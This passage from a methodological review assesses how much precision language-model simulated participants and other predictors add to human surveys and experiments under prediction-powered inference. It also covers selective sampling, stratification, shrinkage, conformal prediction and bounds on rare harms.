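In the study that introduced mixed-subjects designs, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones to estimate how the features of a moral dilemma affect what people decide. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of 13%. About 78 predictions added as much precision as one more human decision. Solving the formula for the PPI correlation gives about 0.35.

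Arbour and colleagues used digital twins in two experiments on default options, one about organ donation and one about green energy. Each had 600 participants, some of whom had to opt in and others to opt out. For each participant, GPT-5.4 received a profile of about 127,000 characters and returned a probability for each version of the choice.

Within the groups, these probabilities correlated with people's choices at 0.13 for organ donation and 0.37 for green energy. Regression adjustment reduced the variance of the estimated effect by 2.1% and 13.7%, respectively. These reductions are calculated from standard errors that may be too small because of the centring problem described earlier, but squaring the correlations gives nearly the same reductions. The untuned correction increased the variance by 36% for organ donation and 8% for green energy.

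Filling in each person's missing response with a prediction put the effects at −28 and −20 percentage points, far from the +4 and +25 in the human data. With groups of about equal size, this method averages the human effect and the predicted one, so the twins must have predicted effects of about −60 points in both experiments. But regression adjustment only needs predictions that separate likely from unlikely choosers within each group, and the green energy predictions did this well enough to be useful.

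A much simpler method performed equally well. GPT-5.4 selected ten relevant traits from each participant's questionnaire scores, and Arbour and colleagues put these into a ridge regression, a standard statistical model. Its predictions had correlations of 0.20 and 0.38. Adding the twins' probabilities to the same regression raised the second correlation to 0.40 and left the first unchanged.

Two commercial experiments gave smaller gains. In one, about 42,600 customers received either a marketing email or none, and the outcome was whether they visited. GPT-5.4's predictions, based on eight facts about each customer, reduced the variance by 1.1%, while a ridge regression on the same facts reduced it by 2.9%.

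The other experiment tested a new way of ranking search results on an online platform. In a sample of 5,000 users, predictions based on each user's past activity reduced the variance by 1.3%. The outcome itself, the number of successful conversions, reduced it by 15.5% when measured for each user before the experiment. Using both reduced it by 16.4%.

Adjusting for ordinary background variables often improves precision at least this much. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social experiments in which such variables reduced the variance by a median of about 25%. In 50 medical trials, the median reduction was 13% for continuous outcomes and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. If a researcher already adjusts for these variables, the simulator adds precision only to the extent that it explains variation they don't.

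A typical correlation falls between those in the organ donation and green energy experiments. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared 1,784 people with their digital twins, which had access to each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the correlation between people's responses and their twins' averaged 0.197, which would add about 4% to the effective sample size.

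### The results side by side

In the table, "≈" marks values calculated from the formula that links correlation to gain, and a dash means only an average gain over many outcomes is available. The rows for Krsteski and colleagues give the range over their four kinds of simulated participants, with tuned λ.

| Study and task | Predictor | Human data | Correlation across people | Gain in effective sample size |
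|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Zhu, health averages | Best language model | Up to 78,132 people | – | 2.6% |
| Wei and Zhu, health averages | Supervised learners | Up to 78,132 people | – | 10% to 12% |
| Wei and Zhu, opinion averages | Best language model | Up to 3,544 people | – | 2.8% |
| Wei and Zhu, opinion averages | Supervised learners | Up to 3,544 people | – | 6.5% to 7.5% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, diet | GPT-4o mini and three small models | 100 people | ≈ 0.11 to 0.35 | 1% to 14% |
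| Krsteski and colleagues, living standards | GPT-4o mini and three small models | 100 people | ≈ 0.12 to 0.25 | 1% to 6% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, Supreme Court | GPT-4o mini and three small models | 100 people | ≈ 0.11 to 0.17 | 1% to 3% |
| Broska and colleagues, moral dilemmas | Language model | 10,000 decisions | ≈ 0.35 | At most 13% |
| Arbour and colleagues, organ donation | GPT-5.4 | 600 people | 0.13 | 2% |
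| Arbour and colleagues, green energy | GPT-5.4 | 600 people | 0.37 | 16% |
| Arbour and colleagues, marketing email | GPT-5.4 | 42,613 people | 0.11 | 1% |
| Arbour and colleagues, search ranking | Language model | 5,000 people | ≈ 0.11 | 1% |
| Peng and colleagues, 164 outcomes | Digital twins | 1,784 people | 0.20 | ≈ 4% |

The three best results for language models, in diet, moral dilemmas and green energy, all correspond to correlations of about 0.35. In two of them, the simulator had information closely related to the outcome. The diet personas drew on what each person had previously reported eating, and the green energy profiles included scales that measure environmental attitudes. In the running example, a reader's trust in the news site, measured before the study, would probably help more than ten more demographic facts.

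At $5 per participant and 10 cents per prediction from a very long profile, two predictions for each of 600 participants cost $120. In the green energy experiment, these predictions added as much precision as 95 more participants, who would have cost about $475. In the organ donation experiment, they added as much as 13 more participants, who would have cost $65.

### Is there evidence of larger gains?

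The highest correlation for a language model in these studies is 0.44, which Wei and Zhu found between GPT-5-mini's predictions and people's answers on self-rated health. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.42. With tuning, a correlation of 0.44 would add about 24% to the effective sample size. A supervised learner reached 0.33 after training on 100 answers, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000, so GPT-5-mini did about as well as a learner trained on nearly 1,000 answers, without needing any. That would be valuable for a new question, but self-rated health is among the most predictable of the 83 outcomes, and readers' beliefs may be much harder to predict.

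Results seem more promising for questions about what people want from life. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else, and asked which life they would want for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. Its answers correlated with people's at 0.33 when it answered directly and at 0.36 when it reasoned first. The answers of two people who saw the same pair correlated at only 0.22. If PPI could use all of the 0.36 correlation, it would add about 15% to the effective sample size.

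Whether simulated participants can add precision depends on the estimand. The study used 21,270 different pairs of lives, and in the main analysis GPT-5.4 had no information about the person choosing. Its predictions correlated with people's choices because it could often identify the life that most people prefer. If the estimand were the share of Americans who prefer one particular life to another, GPT-5.4 would make the same prediction for every person, apart from random variation in its output, and PPI would add no precision.

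The correlation would matter for an average over all the pairs. Similarly, suppose a news site wants to know the average level of belief across a thousand articles and shows each reader one at random. A simulator that predicts which articles are convincing would add precision, even if it made the same prediction for every reader of a given article.

Newer simulators might do better, but the evidence on them mostly concerns averages. For example, the fine-tuned model Chiron came close to the averages and spread of published results, but this does not show that it can predict which readers will believe a claim. In tests by Krsteski and colleagues, the two fine-tuned versions added less precision than the two that relied on prompts.

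Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer. Its predicted population shares for six questions were off by 1.9 to 23.5 percentage points. Its predictions could still correlate usefully with human answers, but Wu and Xiao did not measure how much PPI would gain from them.

None of the PPI tests above used a model newer than GPT-5.4. Better models could raise the correlations, but there are reasons to expect limits.

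### Why the gains are small

People do not answer consistently. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed some participants the same pair of lives again four weeks later, and 74% made the same choice, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.49. This puts a ceiling on any simulator. Write m for a person's probability of choosing a given life. If the two answers share nothing except m, their correlation is

r = Var(m)/Var(Y).

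The best possible simulator would return m itself. Its squared correlation with the answers is the same ratio, so the effective sample size can grow by a factor of at most

1/(1 − r).

With r = 0.49, the limit is 1.96. Even a perfect model of every participant would not quite double the effective sample size.

By the same reasoning, a simulator that ignores differences between people can reach a correlation of at most √0.22, or 0.47, with their answers, because the answers of two people who saw the same pair correlate at 0.22. GPT-5.4 already reached 0.36. To exceed 0.47 and approach the overall limit of 0.70, a simulator would have to predict how individuals differ. When everyone answers the same single question, predicting those differences is the only way a simulator can add precision.

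Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then also their answers to eight questions about attitudes to topics such as money, work and risk. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results.

Specialised models with far richer data face a similar limit. Wei and Zhu cite the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained about 23% of the variation in material hardship, 19% in school grades, and less in the other four outcomes. Used in PPI, the predictions of hardship and grades would increase the effective sample size by 30% and 23% respectively.

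Language models also use the information they get poorly. In the study by Peng and colleagues, simulated participants based on just 14 demographic facts had an average correlation of 0.145, not far below the twins' 0.197. When the prompt contained nothing about the person, the correlation was still 0.080, presumably because people in different experimental groups saw different texts. If so, the correlation within a single group, which determines the gain in an experiment, may be lower than 0.197.

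One explanation is that a simulator exaggerates what a profile implies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that digital twins were more predictable from a few profile facts than the people they represented. The paper suggests that adding facts can make the simulated answers follow the prompt more closely without capturing what makes the individual different.

Wu and Xiao found that telling a simulator more about respondents can make its predictions much worse. In a 2017 survey, 63% of respondents said that men and women are similar in workplace abilities, and Jev, with no information about individuals, predicted 61%. For respondents who described themselves as having traditional values, Jev predicted 16% among men and 20% among women, but the actual figures were 56% and 62%. Power tuning would shrink the exaggerated difference between people with traditional values and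 everyone else, but a single λ would also shrink whatever Jev got right about people's other traits.

### Correlations that do not help

The impressive correlations reported for simulators often come from the replication studies, which compare predicted with actual effects across whole experiments. Hullman and colleagues put this correlation at roughly 0.5 in one large set of studies and 0.85 in another. Each actual effect averages many people's responses, which cancels most of the individual noise. For PPI, the simulator has to predict individual responses, which still contain that noise.

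Correlations across questions can also be misleading. Suppose a researcher asks readers whether they believe each of many claims, and the share of people who believe a claim is spread evenly between 10% and 90%. A simulator predicts each share exactly but makes the same prediction for every reader. Across the claims, its predictions correlate at about 0.46 with a typical reader's answers. They would add no precision to the estimate for any single claim, though, because they don't vary from reader to reader.

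Peng and colleagues say their twins seemed to do much worse than the ones Park and colleagues built from interviews because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across questions for each person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question.

Accuracy scores have the same weakness. Peng and colleagues tested twins from the project that reported 88% relative accuracy. In the new studies, the twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, on a measure that falls as an answer gets further from the person's real one. A model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and uniformly random answers scored 62.9%. Nearly all of the twins' advantage over random answers came from predicting what people in general would say.

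Hullman and colleagues also blame the estimators, since the original PPI makes poor use of weak predictions. Tests by Krsteski and colleagues and by Arbour and colleagues show that power tuning fixes most of this problem. More flexible methods may add a little precision, for instance by giving predictions more weight in groups where they are accurate. But when human participants are drawn purely at random, no such method can estimate a population average more precisely than it could if it knew the true average response for every profile. If the profiles explain 10% of the variation in responses, the gain cannot exceed 11%.

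## Can the human responses be chosen or reused to gain more?

The 11% limit in the previous section applies when the researcher draws people purely at random. A researcher who has everyone's profile in advance can survey a larger share of the people whose answers are hard to predict. When a study covers many related questions, answers to some can also improve the estimates for others.

### Asking people whose answers are hard to predict

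Suppose the researcher has a list of M = 10,400 readers and can pay for about 400 answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, select each person with a probability π that depends on the profile. The estimate is

average over the whole list of [f + (R/π)(Y − f)],

where R is 1 for people who answer and 0 for everyone else. This is the corrected outcome from design-based supervised learning, so the estimate is unbiased for any known π above zero. Its variance is

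(1/M) × [Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]].

A large error adds most to the variance where π is small. The best π for each profile is therefore proportional to the square root of that profile's expected squared error. If f is a reader's true probability of believing the claim, the expected squared error is f(1 − f), which is largest at f = 0.5.

For example, suppose half the readers are sceptics, and that 5% of the sceptics and 55% of the other readers believe the claim. The table compares ways of allocating 400 answers. In the last three rows, the model is overconfident about the sceptics and gives them a 0.1% probability of believing the claim instead of 5%.

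| Predictions for sceptics | How the researcher selects people | Sceptics asked | Others asked | As precise as this many people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (5%) | At random | 200 | 200 | 560 |
| Correct (5%) | By uncertainty | 122 | 278 | 644 |
| Overconfident (0.1%) | At random | 200 | 200 | 556 |
| Overconfident (0.1%) | By uncertainty | 24 | 376 | 303 |
| Overconfident (0.1%) | Average of the two rules | 112 | 288 | 632 |

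If the predictions are correct, choosing whom to ask adds 15% to the effective sample size, on top of what PPI gains from a random sample. This gain arises because one group is much more predictable than the other. If every reader's chance of believing the claim were between 20% and 80%, the square root of f(1 − f) would range only from 0.4 to 0.5, and the best selection would add at most 1.25%.

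Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a Pew survey that asked Americans whether they approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging after the 2020 election. Pew pays its panel members by the number of questions they answer, so it could save money by putting a question to only some of them. A supervised model predicted approval from facts such as age, education and party. Selecting people by uncertainty needed about 25% fewer answers than PPI with random selection, and over 70% fewer than a survey without predictions.

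Most of the saving therefore came from the predictions, which must have had a correlation of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with the answers. Approval of a party's leader is unusually easy to predict from a person's own party. The learner had also trained on half of the survey's data, and the savings are calculated without counting those answers.

### When the model's confidence is wrong

Overconfidence barely matters when the researcher selects people at random, as the table shows. When the researcher selects by uncertainty, overconfidence makes the estimate from 400 people less precise than one from 400 people without a model. Each of the 24 sceptics represents about 218 people, so one believer among them raises the estimated share by 2.1 percentage points.

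In about three studies out of ten, none of the 24 would believe the claim. The estimate would then be about 2.5 points too low on average, and the interval would be too narrow because nothing in the data would show that believers had been missed. When selection probabilities are small, guaranteeing 95% coverage requires a larger sample.

A simple remedy is to average the selection rule with random selection, so that no selection probability gets close to zero. In the example, an equal mix recovers nearly all of the benefit. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mix that minimises the estimated variance, while allowing for the fact that the estimates of the model's errors may be wrong. When they returned to the Pew data with a learner trained on too few answers, selecting by uncertainty did worse than random selection, and the mixed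 rule did better than both. In large samples the best mix cannot be worse than either rule, but researchers need good estimates of the errors to find it.

The researcher can also update the model during the survey. Zrnic and Candès started with a model trained on only 10 answers and retrained it after every 100 new ones. Their method needed 30% to 35% fewer answers than PPI with the original model. The estimate remains valid because each person's prediction and selection probability depend only on answers from earlier people.

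In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to label texts and give the probability that each label was right. As human labels came in, a second model learned how stated confidence related to actual errors, and this relationship was used to choose which texts people would label next. The final estimate also used a tuned λ. The table shows the change in effective sample size with 500 human labels, compared with using human labels alone.

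| Quantity estimated | Selected texts, tuned λ | Random texts, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on how polite a request seems | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of words like "we" on how polite a request seems | +319% | −8% |
| Link between words like "proven" and a headline's stance on global warming | +103% | +14% |
| Share of articles that lean left | +30% | +21% |
| Share of articles that lean right | +64% | +61% |

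The two columns differ in both selection and tuning, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of selection. Even so, the difference is small for the two shares, the quantities most like the share of readers who believe a claim.

GPT-4o's confidence may explain little of the largest gain. For the two politeness effects, the selection rule also favours the texts that are most informative about the coefficient, usually those with the rarer feature. If 7% of requests contained words like "we", labelling equal numbers of requests with and without them would almost quadruple the effective sample size, even without a language model.

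Gligorić and colleagues also added random noise to the confidence scores for the global warming headlines. As the noise grew, the scores lost most of their relation to accuracy, but the gain fell only from 43% to 41%. They credit power tuning for this robustness. It also suggests that the confidence scores contributed little to the gain in the first place. (The main test put the gain for the same quantity at 103%, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

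Gligorić and colleagues write that wrong confidence scores can never hurt the estimate, but this holds only for a given selection rule. They acknowledge that poorly chosen selection probabilities can make the result worse than human labels alone, because tuning λ protects against bad predictions but not against a poor choice of whom to ask.

### Sorting people into groups first

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, use a coarser form of selection. The researcher divides the population into groups called strata, for example by predicted belief, and decides how many people to ask in each. Each stratum gets its own rectifier and its own λ, and the estimate is

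sum over strata of w × [mean Y in the sample + λ × (mean f in the file − mean f in the sample)],

where w is the stratum's share of the population. If the researcher samples each stratum in proportion to its size, the variance in large samples is never higher than that of PPI++. The best allocation asks more people in strata where Y − λf varies more, and Fisch and colleagues estimate this variation from the model's confidence.

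In one test, people judged whether a program's summaries were faithful to the original documents. With ten strata, 300 human ratings gave about the same precision as 600 ratings without predictions.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) investigated where such gains come from. They used human judgements of AI output, mostly about which of two responses was better or whether cited evidence supported an answer. Their simplest method sorted the outputs into ten strata by a model's score, sampled from each in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human judgements. Without these strata, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher in the tests on preferences.

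Adding a PPI correction to the stratified average reduced the error by only 1.0% to 5.3%, even with the best possible λ for each stratum, which a researcher could not know. This makes sense because everyone in a stratum has nearly the same prediction, which leaves the correction little to adjust.

The researcher in the running case could similarly sort the 10,400 readers into ten equal groups by predicted belief, ask 40 people in each, and average all the answers. With a correlation of 0.4, this should reduce the variance by almost 16%, about as much as tuned PPI, without estimating λ. PPI is still useful when the human answers already exist or the researcher can't invite people by profile.

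Unequal allocation was much riskier. When Liu and colleagues allocated human judgements by the model's confidence, the error fell for 13 of 19 question-answering systems, but the changes ranged from a 50% fall to a 72% rise. In the worst case, the model rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certain to have good support, so the rule cut that stratum from 25 judgements to five. People found good support for only 77% of those answers.

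A pilot sample can show where people's judgements vary. For 17 of the 19 systems, combining pilot results with the model's confidence gave lower error than confidence alone. But the nominal 95% intervals then covered the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, partly because the pilot answers influenced both the later selection and their own weight in the estimate. In the preference tests, the same approach improved only one of eight cases. Proportional sampling within strata therefore seems a sensible default.

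### Learning the model's errors from related questions

Suppose the researcher wants a separate estimate for each of 50 articles but can afford only 40 readers per article. Although the simulator may make similar mistakes on all the articles, applying the same pooled correction to every article would bias the separate estimates, just as it biases comparisons between groups.

Emmenegger and colleagues keep a separate correction for each task, here an article, and use the other tasks only to improve the predictions:

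1. Collect the real and predicted responses from every task except the one of interest.
2. Fit a curve that gives the average real response for each predicted value. They use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls.
3. Use the curve to convert the predictions for the task of interest.
4. Apply PPI to the converted predictions, with a rectifier from that task's own responses.

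The curve does not depend on the responses that later correct it, so it can be treated like a simulator trained on outside data. If the other tasks are misleading, the interval widens, but the estimate is still unbiased. A second version of the method blends the shared curve with one fitted to the task's own responses. This version protects against tasks that differ a lot, but needs more responses per task to work well.

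As explained earlier, a straight-line conversion adds nothing to tuned PPI in large samples. Emmenegger and colleagues also calculate the most that a curve can add. Write R² for the share of the variation in responses that the best curve explains, and ρ² for the share that a straight line explains. For a large population, the greatest possible reduction in variance is

(Var(Y)/n) × (R² − ρ²).

Suppose the predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while actual belief stays at 20% until the prediction reaches 0.6 and then rises steadily to 70% at a prediction of 1. Here ρ² is 0.077 and R² is 0.111. With a very large file, tuned PPI makes 400 people as informative as 433, and the perfect curve would make them as informative as 450.

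With only 20 or 40 responses per task, learning from other tasks also saves the researcher from having to estimate λ from so few responses, because the curve already puts the predictions on the right scale. Even a straight line could help in this way, since the theorem that rules out a gain from it applies to large samples.

### The election audit

Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to study whether AI systems answer questions about an election differently depending on who is asking. They used answers that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave to 186 questions just before the 2024 American presidential election. Some prompts began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Black", and others contained only the question.

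Each task compared one model's answers under two such openings. There were 21 pairs of openings about race and three about party, which made 72 tasks across the three models. For 40 questions in each task, about five people per question rated how similar the two answers were in "deep meaning", which included facts, tone and framing but excluded formatting and superficial wording. The four possible ratings became scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the average counted as the true similarity. The 5,760 people, recruited online, gave about 14,400 ratings. GPT-5-mini predicted the similarity for all 186 questions.

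The intervals from the shared curve were the narrowest, and the blended version caught up as the number of rated pairs grew. Emmenegger and colleagues plot the widths but do not give the numbers. They fixed λ at 1 because, in a test with artificial labels, tuning it on so few responses made the intervals too narrow. Part of the improvement over ordinary PPI may therefore come from rescaling the predictions, which tuning λ would also have done in a larger sample.

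The paper does not report the estimated similarities, so it is unclear whether the models treated users differently. Answering that would also require comparing two answers to exactly the same prompt, since a language model can give different answers each time. As Emmenegger and colleagues point out, somebody also has to decide how large a difference between two answers matters.

### Annotators are not participants

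The people in the audit were annotators who judged texts, not voters whose own beliefs or decisions were the outcome. The studies by Gligorić, Fisch, Liu and their colleagues also used annotators, while the Pew survey measured respondents' own opinions. This difference affects both the gains and the meaning of the result.

In annotation studies, the researcher samples texts, and a prediction is useful if it distinguishes one text from another. In the running case, everyone reads the same article, so the simulator has to distinguish one reader from another, which is much harder. The large gains in annotation are therefore poor evidence of how much simulated readers can add.

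Averaging the ratings of several annotators also reduces noise. Suppose two annotators' ratings of the same texts correlate at 0.4. With one rating per text, even the best possible predictor could multiply the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7. With an average of five ratings per text, the limit rises to about 4.3, but each text costs five times as much to rate. Researchers can't average away disagreement between participants in the same way, because it is part of what they want to measure.

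Selection is also easier with texts than with readers. A researcher can send any text to an annotator with an exactly known probability, but an invited reader may decline. For readers, the π in the formula is therefore the chance of being invited times the unknown chance that an invited reader answers.

Cross-task recalibration should work for participants too if each article is treated as a task. When the same reader answers about several articles, that reader's other answers would help fit the curve, so the researcher should leave out the reader as well as the article, or recruit different readers for each article.

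The meaning of the interval also changes. An interval from annotators might show that people judge 20% of a system's answers to be misleading. It would not show how many readers those answers mislead, because people read differently when asked to look for a misleading claim than when they come across it in the news.

### Shrinking many estimates toward each other

A researcher with 50 estimates can also move each one toward their average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose belief averages 30% across the articles, the true shares have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each PPI estimate has a standard error of 7 points. Most of the variation between the estimates is then noise. The best linear shrinkage keeps a fraction

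5²/(5² + 7²) = 0.34

of each estimate's distance from 30%. An estimate of 50% becomes 36.8%. Over all the articles, the typical error falls from 7 points to 4.1, as if the researcher had asked almost three times as many readers.

Shrinkage biases the estimates for unusual articles. If 45% of readers believe one such article, its shrunken estimate averages only 35%. An interval based on the typical error of 4.1 points would contain the true share for this article only about 20% of the time, even though intervals built this way contain the true share 95% of the time on average across all the articles.

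In practice the researcher estimates the amount of shrinkage from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. Li and Ignatiadis (2025) developed a version for PPI across many tasks. As Emmenegger and colleagues explain, shrinkage usually reduces the average error across tasks but can invalidate the interval for any single task. Shrinking only the weights λ toward each other is safer, because a task's estimate stays unbiased for any λ that does not depend on that task's own responses.

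Shrinkage suits a news site that wants the smallest total error over its 50 articles. A researcher making a claim about one article needs an interval that is valid for that article. Cross-task recalibration can provide one, because the final correction uses only that article's readers.

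## Does a valid average say anything about particular readers or rare harms?

An interval that is valid for one article still describes only the average over that article's readers. Suppose a text raises the wellbeing of 95% of its readers by 1 point on a 100-point scale and lowers it by 10 points for the other 5%. The mean effect is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45.

If a researcher could measure each person's change exactly, the changes would have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and with 400 readers the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. This interval is valid, but a text that helps every reader by 0.45 points has the same mean, so the researcher cannot use the interval to distinguish the two texts. A better simulator would only narrow the interval around +0.45.

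### Small groups

The researcher can ask about a group instead, such as readers with an anxiety disorder. PPI's guarantee holds for the group only if the correction comes from the group's own members. A correction pooled across groups can make one group's estimate worse, as it did for women in the diet survey that Krsteski and colleagues used. Wei and Zhu advise researchers to assess both the predictions and the correction within each group, because predictions can be accurate overall but poor for a small group.

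A group that makes up 2% of the population contributes about eight people to a random sample of 400. If 30% of the group believe the claim, the interval from eight people extends 32 percentage points either side of the estimate. For an outcome that affects 10% of the group, the standard interval contains the true value only 56% of the time, mainly because 43% of samples of eight include nobody with the outcome. Chen and colleagues found that their formulas for power and sample size differed noticeably from simulated results when there were fewer than 20 human responses.

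The simulator adds little here. The researcher can choose λ from the other 392 readers without biasing the group's estimate, but with a correlation of 0.4, the eight people are then only as informative as about nine and a half would be without the simulator. If λ comes from the eight themselves, the correlation must exceed 0.41 for the simulator to help, by the threshold that Mani and colleagues derived, so the same simulator would make the estimate slightly worse. To know as much about this group as about the whole country, the researcher needs 400 of its members, which would take a purely random sample of 20,000 people.

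### One reader at a time

Conformal prediction is a method for predicting individual responses with a guarantee that, like PPI's, does not depend on the quality of the model. Suppose readers rate the claim's credibility from 0 to 100, and the simulator was fixed in advance. The simplest version has three steps:

1. For each of the 400 people in the human sample, calculate the size of the simulator's error, |Y − f|.
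2. Sort the errors and take the 381st smallest, q. (The rank is 95% of 401, rounded up.)
3. For a new reader with prediction f, report the interval from f − q to f + q.

If the new reader comes from the same population, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the 401. The probability that it is among the 381 smallest is 381/401, or just over 95%. A poor simulator makes q large. With q = 45, a reader with a predicted rating of 40 gets an interval from 0 to 85, which is valid but not very informative.

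The 95% is also an average over readers, which statisticians call marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts an interval for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The intervals could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25. Similarly, for the text at the start of this section, a forecast of exactly +1 point for everyone is right for 95% of readers but wrong for every reader whom the text harms.

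A particular reader would want conditional coverage, meaning that the interval is right 95% of the time for people with exactly that reader's profile. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible population. If profiles contain continuous measurements, almost no profile in the human sample will exactly match the new reader's. Unless the researcher assumes that similar people respond similarly, responses at this profile could differ sharply from those at nearby profiles, and the data would not reveal it. A method that guards against every such difference must produce intervals of infinite expected length or, on a 0–100 scale, intervals too wide to be informative. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the mean or median response at a given profile, so estimating that average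 instead of predicting one person's answer does not avoid the problem.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. If δ is 2%, a crude solution is to use 99.9% intervals, because intervals that miss at most 0.1% of all readers can't miss more than 5% of any group that contains at least 2% of them. The main theorem shows that, when profiles are continuous, no method can do essentially better than this kind of solution. With 400 people, step 2 would require the 401st smallest of 400 errors, which does not exist, so the interval would have to cover the whole scale.

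Researchers can get guarantees for groups they list in advance. If the groups don't overlap, the researcher repeats the three steps within each one. If they do overlap, Barber and colleagues give each reader the widest interval required by any group the reader belongs to. A 95% interval needs at least 19 people from a group, so the eight in the example are too few. The guarantee also becomes less useful as the list grows, because the impossibility result applies again once the list of groups is rich enough.

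These results rule out guarantees that require no assumptions. A researcher who assumes that responses change smoothly with age or income can get approximate conditional coverage in large samples. That assumption may well be reasonable for credibility ratings, but it is harder to defend for a harm that depends on something missing from the profile.

### How many people did the text harm?

Conformal prediction concerns how a person will respond to a text. Measuring harm requires comparing that response with the one the same person would have given without the text, and nobody can observe both. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a perfect experiment of unlimited size generally can't determine how many people a change harmed.

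Suppose 30% of readers believe the false claim whether they read the original article or the version with a correction, so the average effect is zero. A reader is harmed if they would reject the claim after reading the original but believe it after reading the corrected version, perhaps because the correction seemed condescending. All three populations in the table would produce these same percentages.

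| Population | Believe either way | Harmed by the correction | Helped by the correction | Reject either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction affects nobody | 30% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| The two responses are unrelated | 9% | 21% | 21% | 49% |
| As many as possible change | 0% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The share of harmed readers can lie anywhere from 0% to 30%. In general, if b₀ and b₁ are the shares with the bad outcome under the old and new versions, the share harmed lies between

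max(b₁ − b₀, 0) and min(1 − b₀, b₁).

Kallus proves that these limits are the tightest possible without further information, and that profiles can narrow them. To use the profiles, the researcher calculates the limits for each kind of reader and averages them. Suppose half the readers are sceptics and, with either version, 5% of the sceptics and 55% of the other readers believe the claim. The upper limit then falls from 30% to 25%.

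Profiles can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in the average. If the correction raises belief from 10% to 50% in half of the readers and lowers it from 50% to 10% in the other half, the average effect is zero, but between 20% and 30% of all readers must be harmed. The exact share is known only in special cases, such as when everyone with the same profile would respond identically to one of the versions.

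A researcher could use a simulator to predict how each profile would respond to both versions and count the simulated people who get worse, but PPI cannot correct that count. The rectifier needs real values to compare with the predicted ones, and no human participant in the experiment responds to both versions. The predictions are still useful as part of the profile when the researcher calculates the limits. Kallus's estimates of the limits remain valid, though wider than necessary, even when most of the models behind them are wrong.

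Measuring each person before and after they read the text comes closer to measuring individual harm. This works only if the researcher can assume that the person would not have changed without reading it.

### A harm that affects one reader in a thousand

Suppose the article falsely claims that a common heart medicine is dangerous, and 1 reader in 1,000 stops taking it as a result. For simplicity, assume that the researcher can recognise every such case. The researcher tests 500 readers. The probability that none of them stops is

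0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61.

When that happens, every human response is zero, so the covariance between responses and predictions is zero. Power tuning therefore sets λ to zero, the estimate and its standard error are zero, and the standard interval runs from 0% to 0%. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records in a collection meet a criterion, identifies the same problem and replaces this interval with an upper bound.

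The standard interval contains the true rate of 0.1% in only 39% of repeated studies. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that, for any fixed sample size, this coverage falls to zero as the true rate does. Coverage also doesn't improve steadily with larger samples. For a true rate of 0.5%, it rises to 94.5% with 591 people, then drops to 79.2% with 592. With 592 people, the interval from a sample with exactly one case ends just below 0.5%, so it no longer contains the true rate.

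An exact bound asks a different question: how high could the rate be if a sample with no harm still had a 5% chance of occurring? Solving

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives p = 0.6%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, close to the "rule of three" that doctors use, which divides 3 by the number of people. If a million people read the article, the test is compatible with anything from no harmed readers to about 6,000. The true number is 1,000.

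A single best guess can look more reassuring than the evidence allows. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson compare a treatment with a known complication rate of 0.1% to a new one that doctors have used 500 times without a complication. Their formula, 2/(5n), where n is the number of uses, puts the new treatment's risk at 0.08%, slightly below the old one's. But a new treatment exactly as dangerous as the old one would have a 61% chance of causing no complications in 500 uses. The formula is reasonable for ranking treatments when someone has to choose now, but a safety claim needs the upper bound on the risk.

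The bound is higher still when the researcher watches for several harms. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the bound log(M/α)/n, where M is the number of possible kinds of event, α is the accepted error rate and n is the sample size. If a researcher watches for 20 kinds of harm in 500 readers and sees none, the bound on the probability of the most common kind is 1.2% at a 5% error rate. The paper also derives tighter bounds for cases where some kinds do occur. Correcting only for the kinds that did not appear is invalid, because which kinds those are depends on the data.

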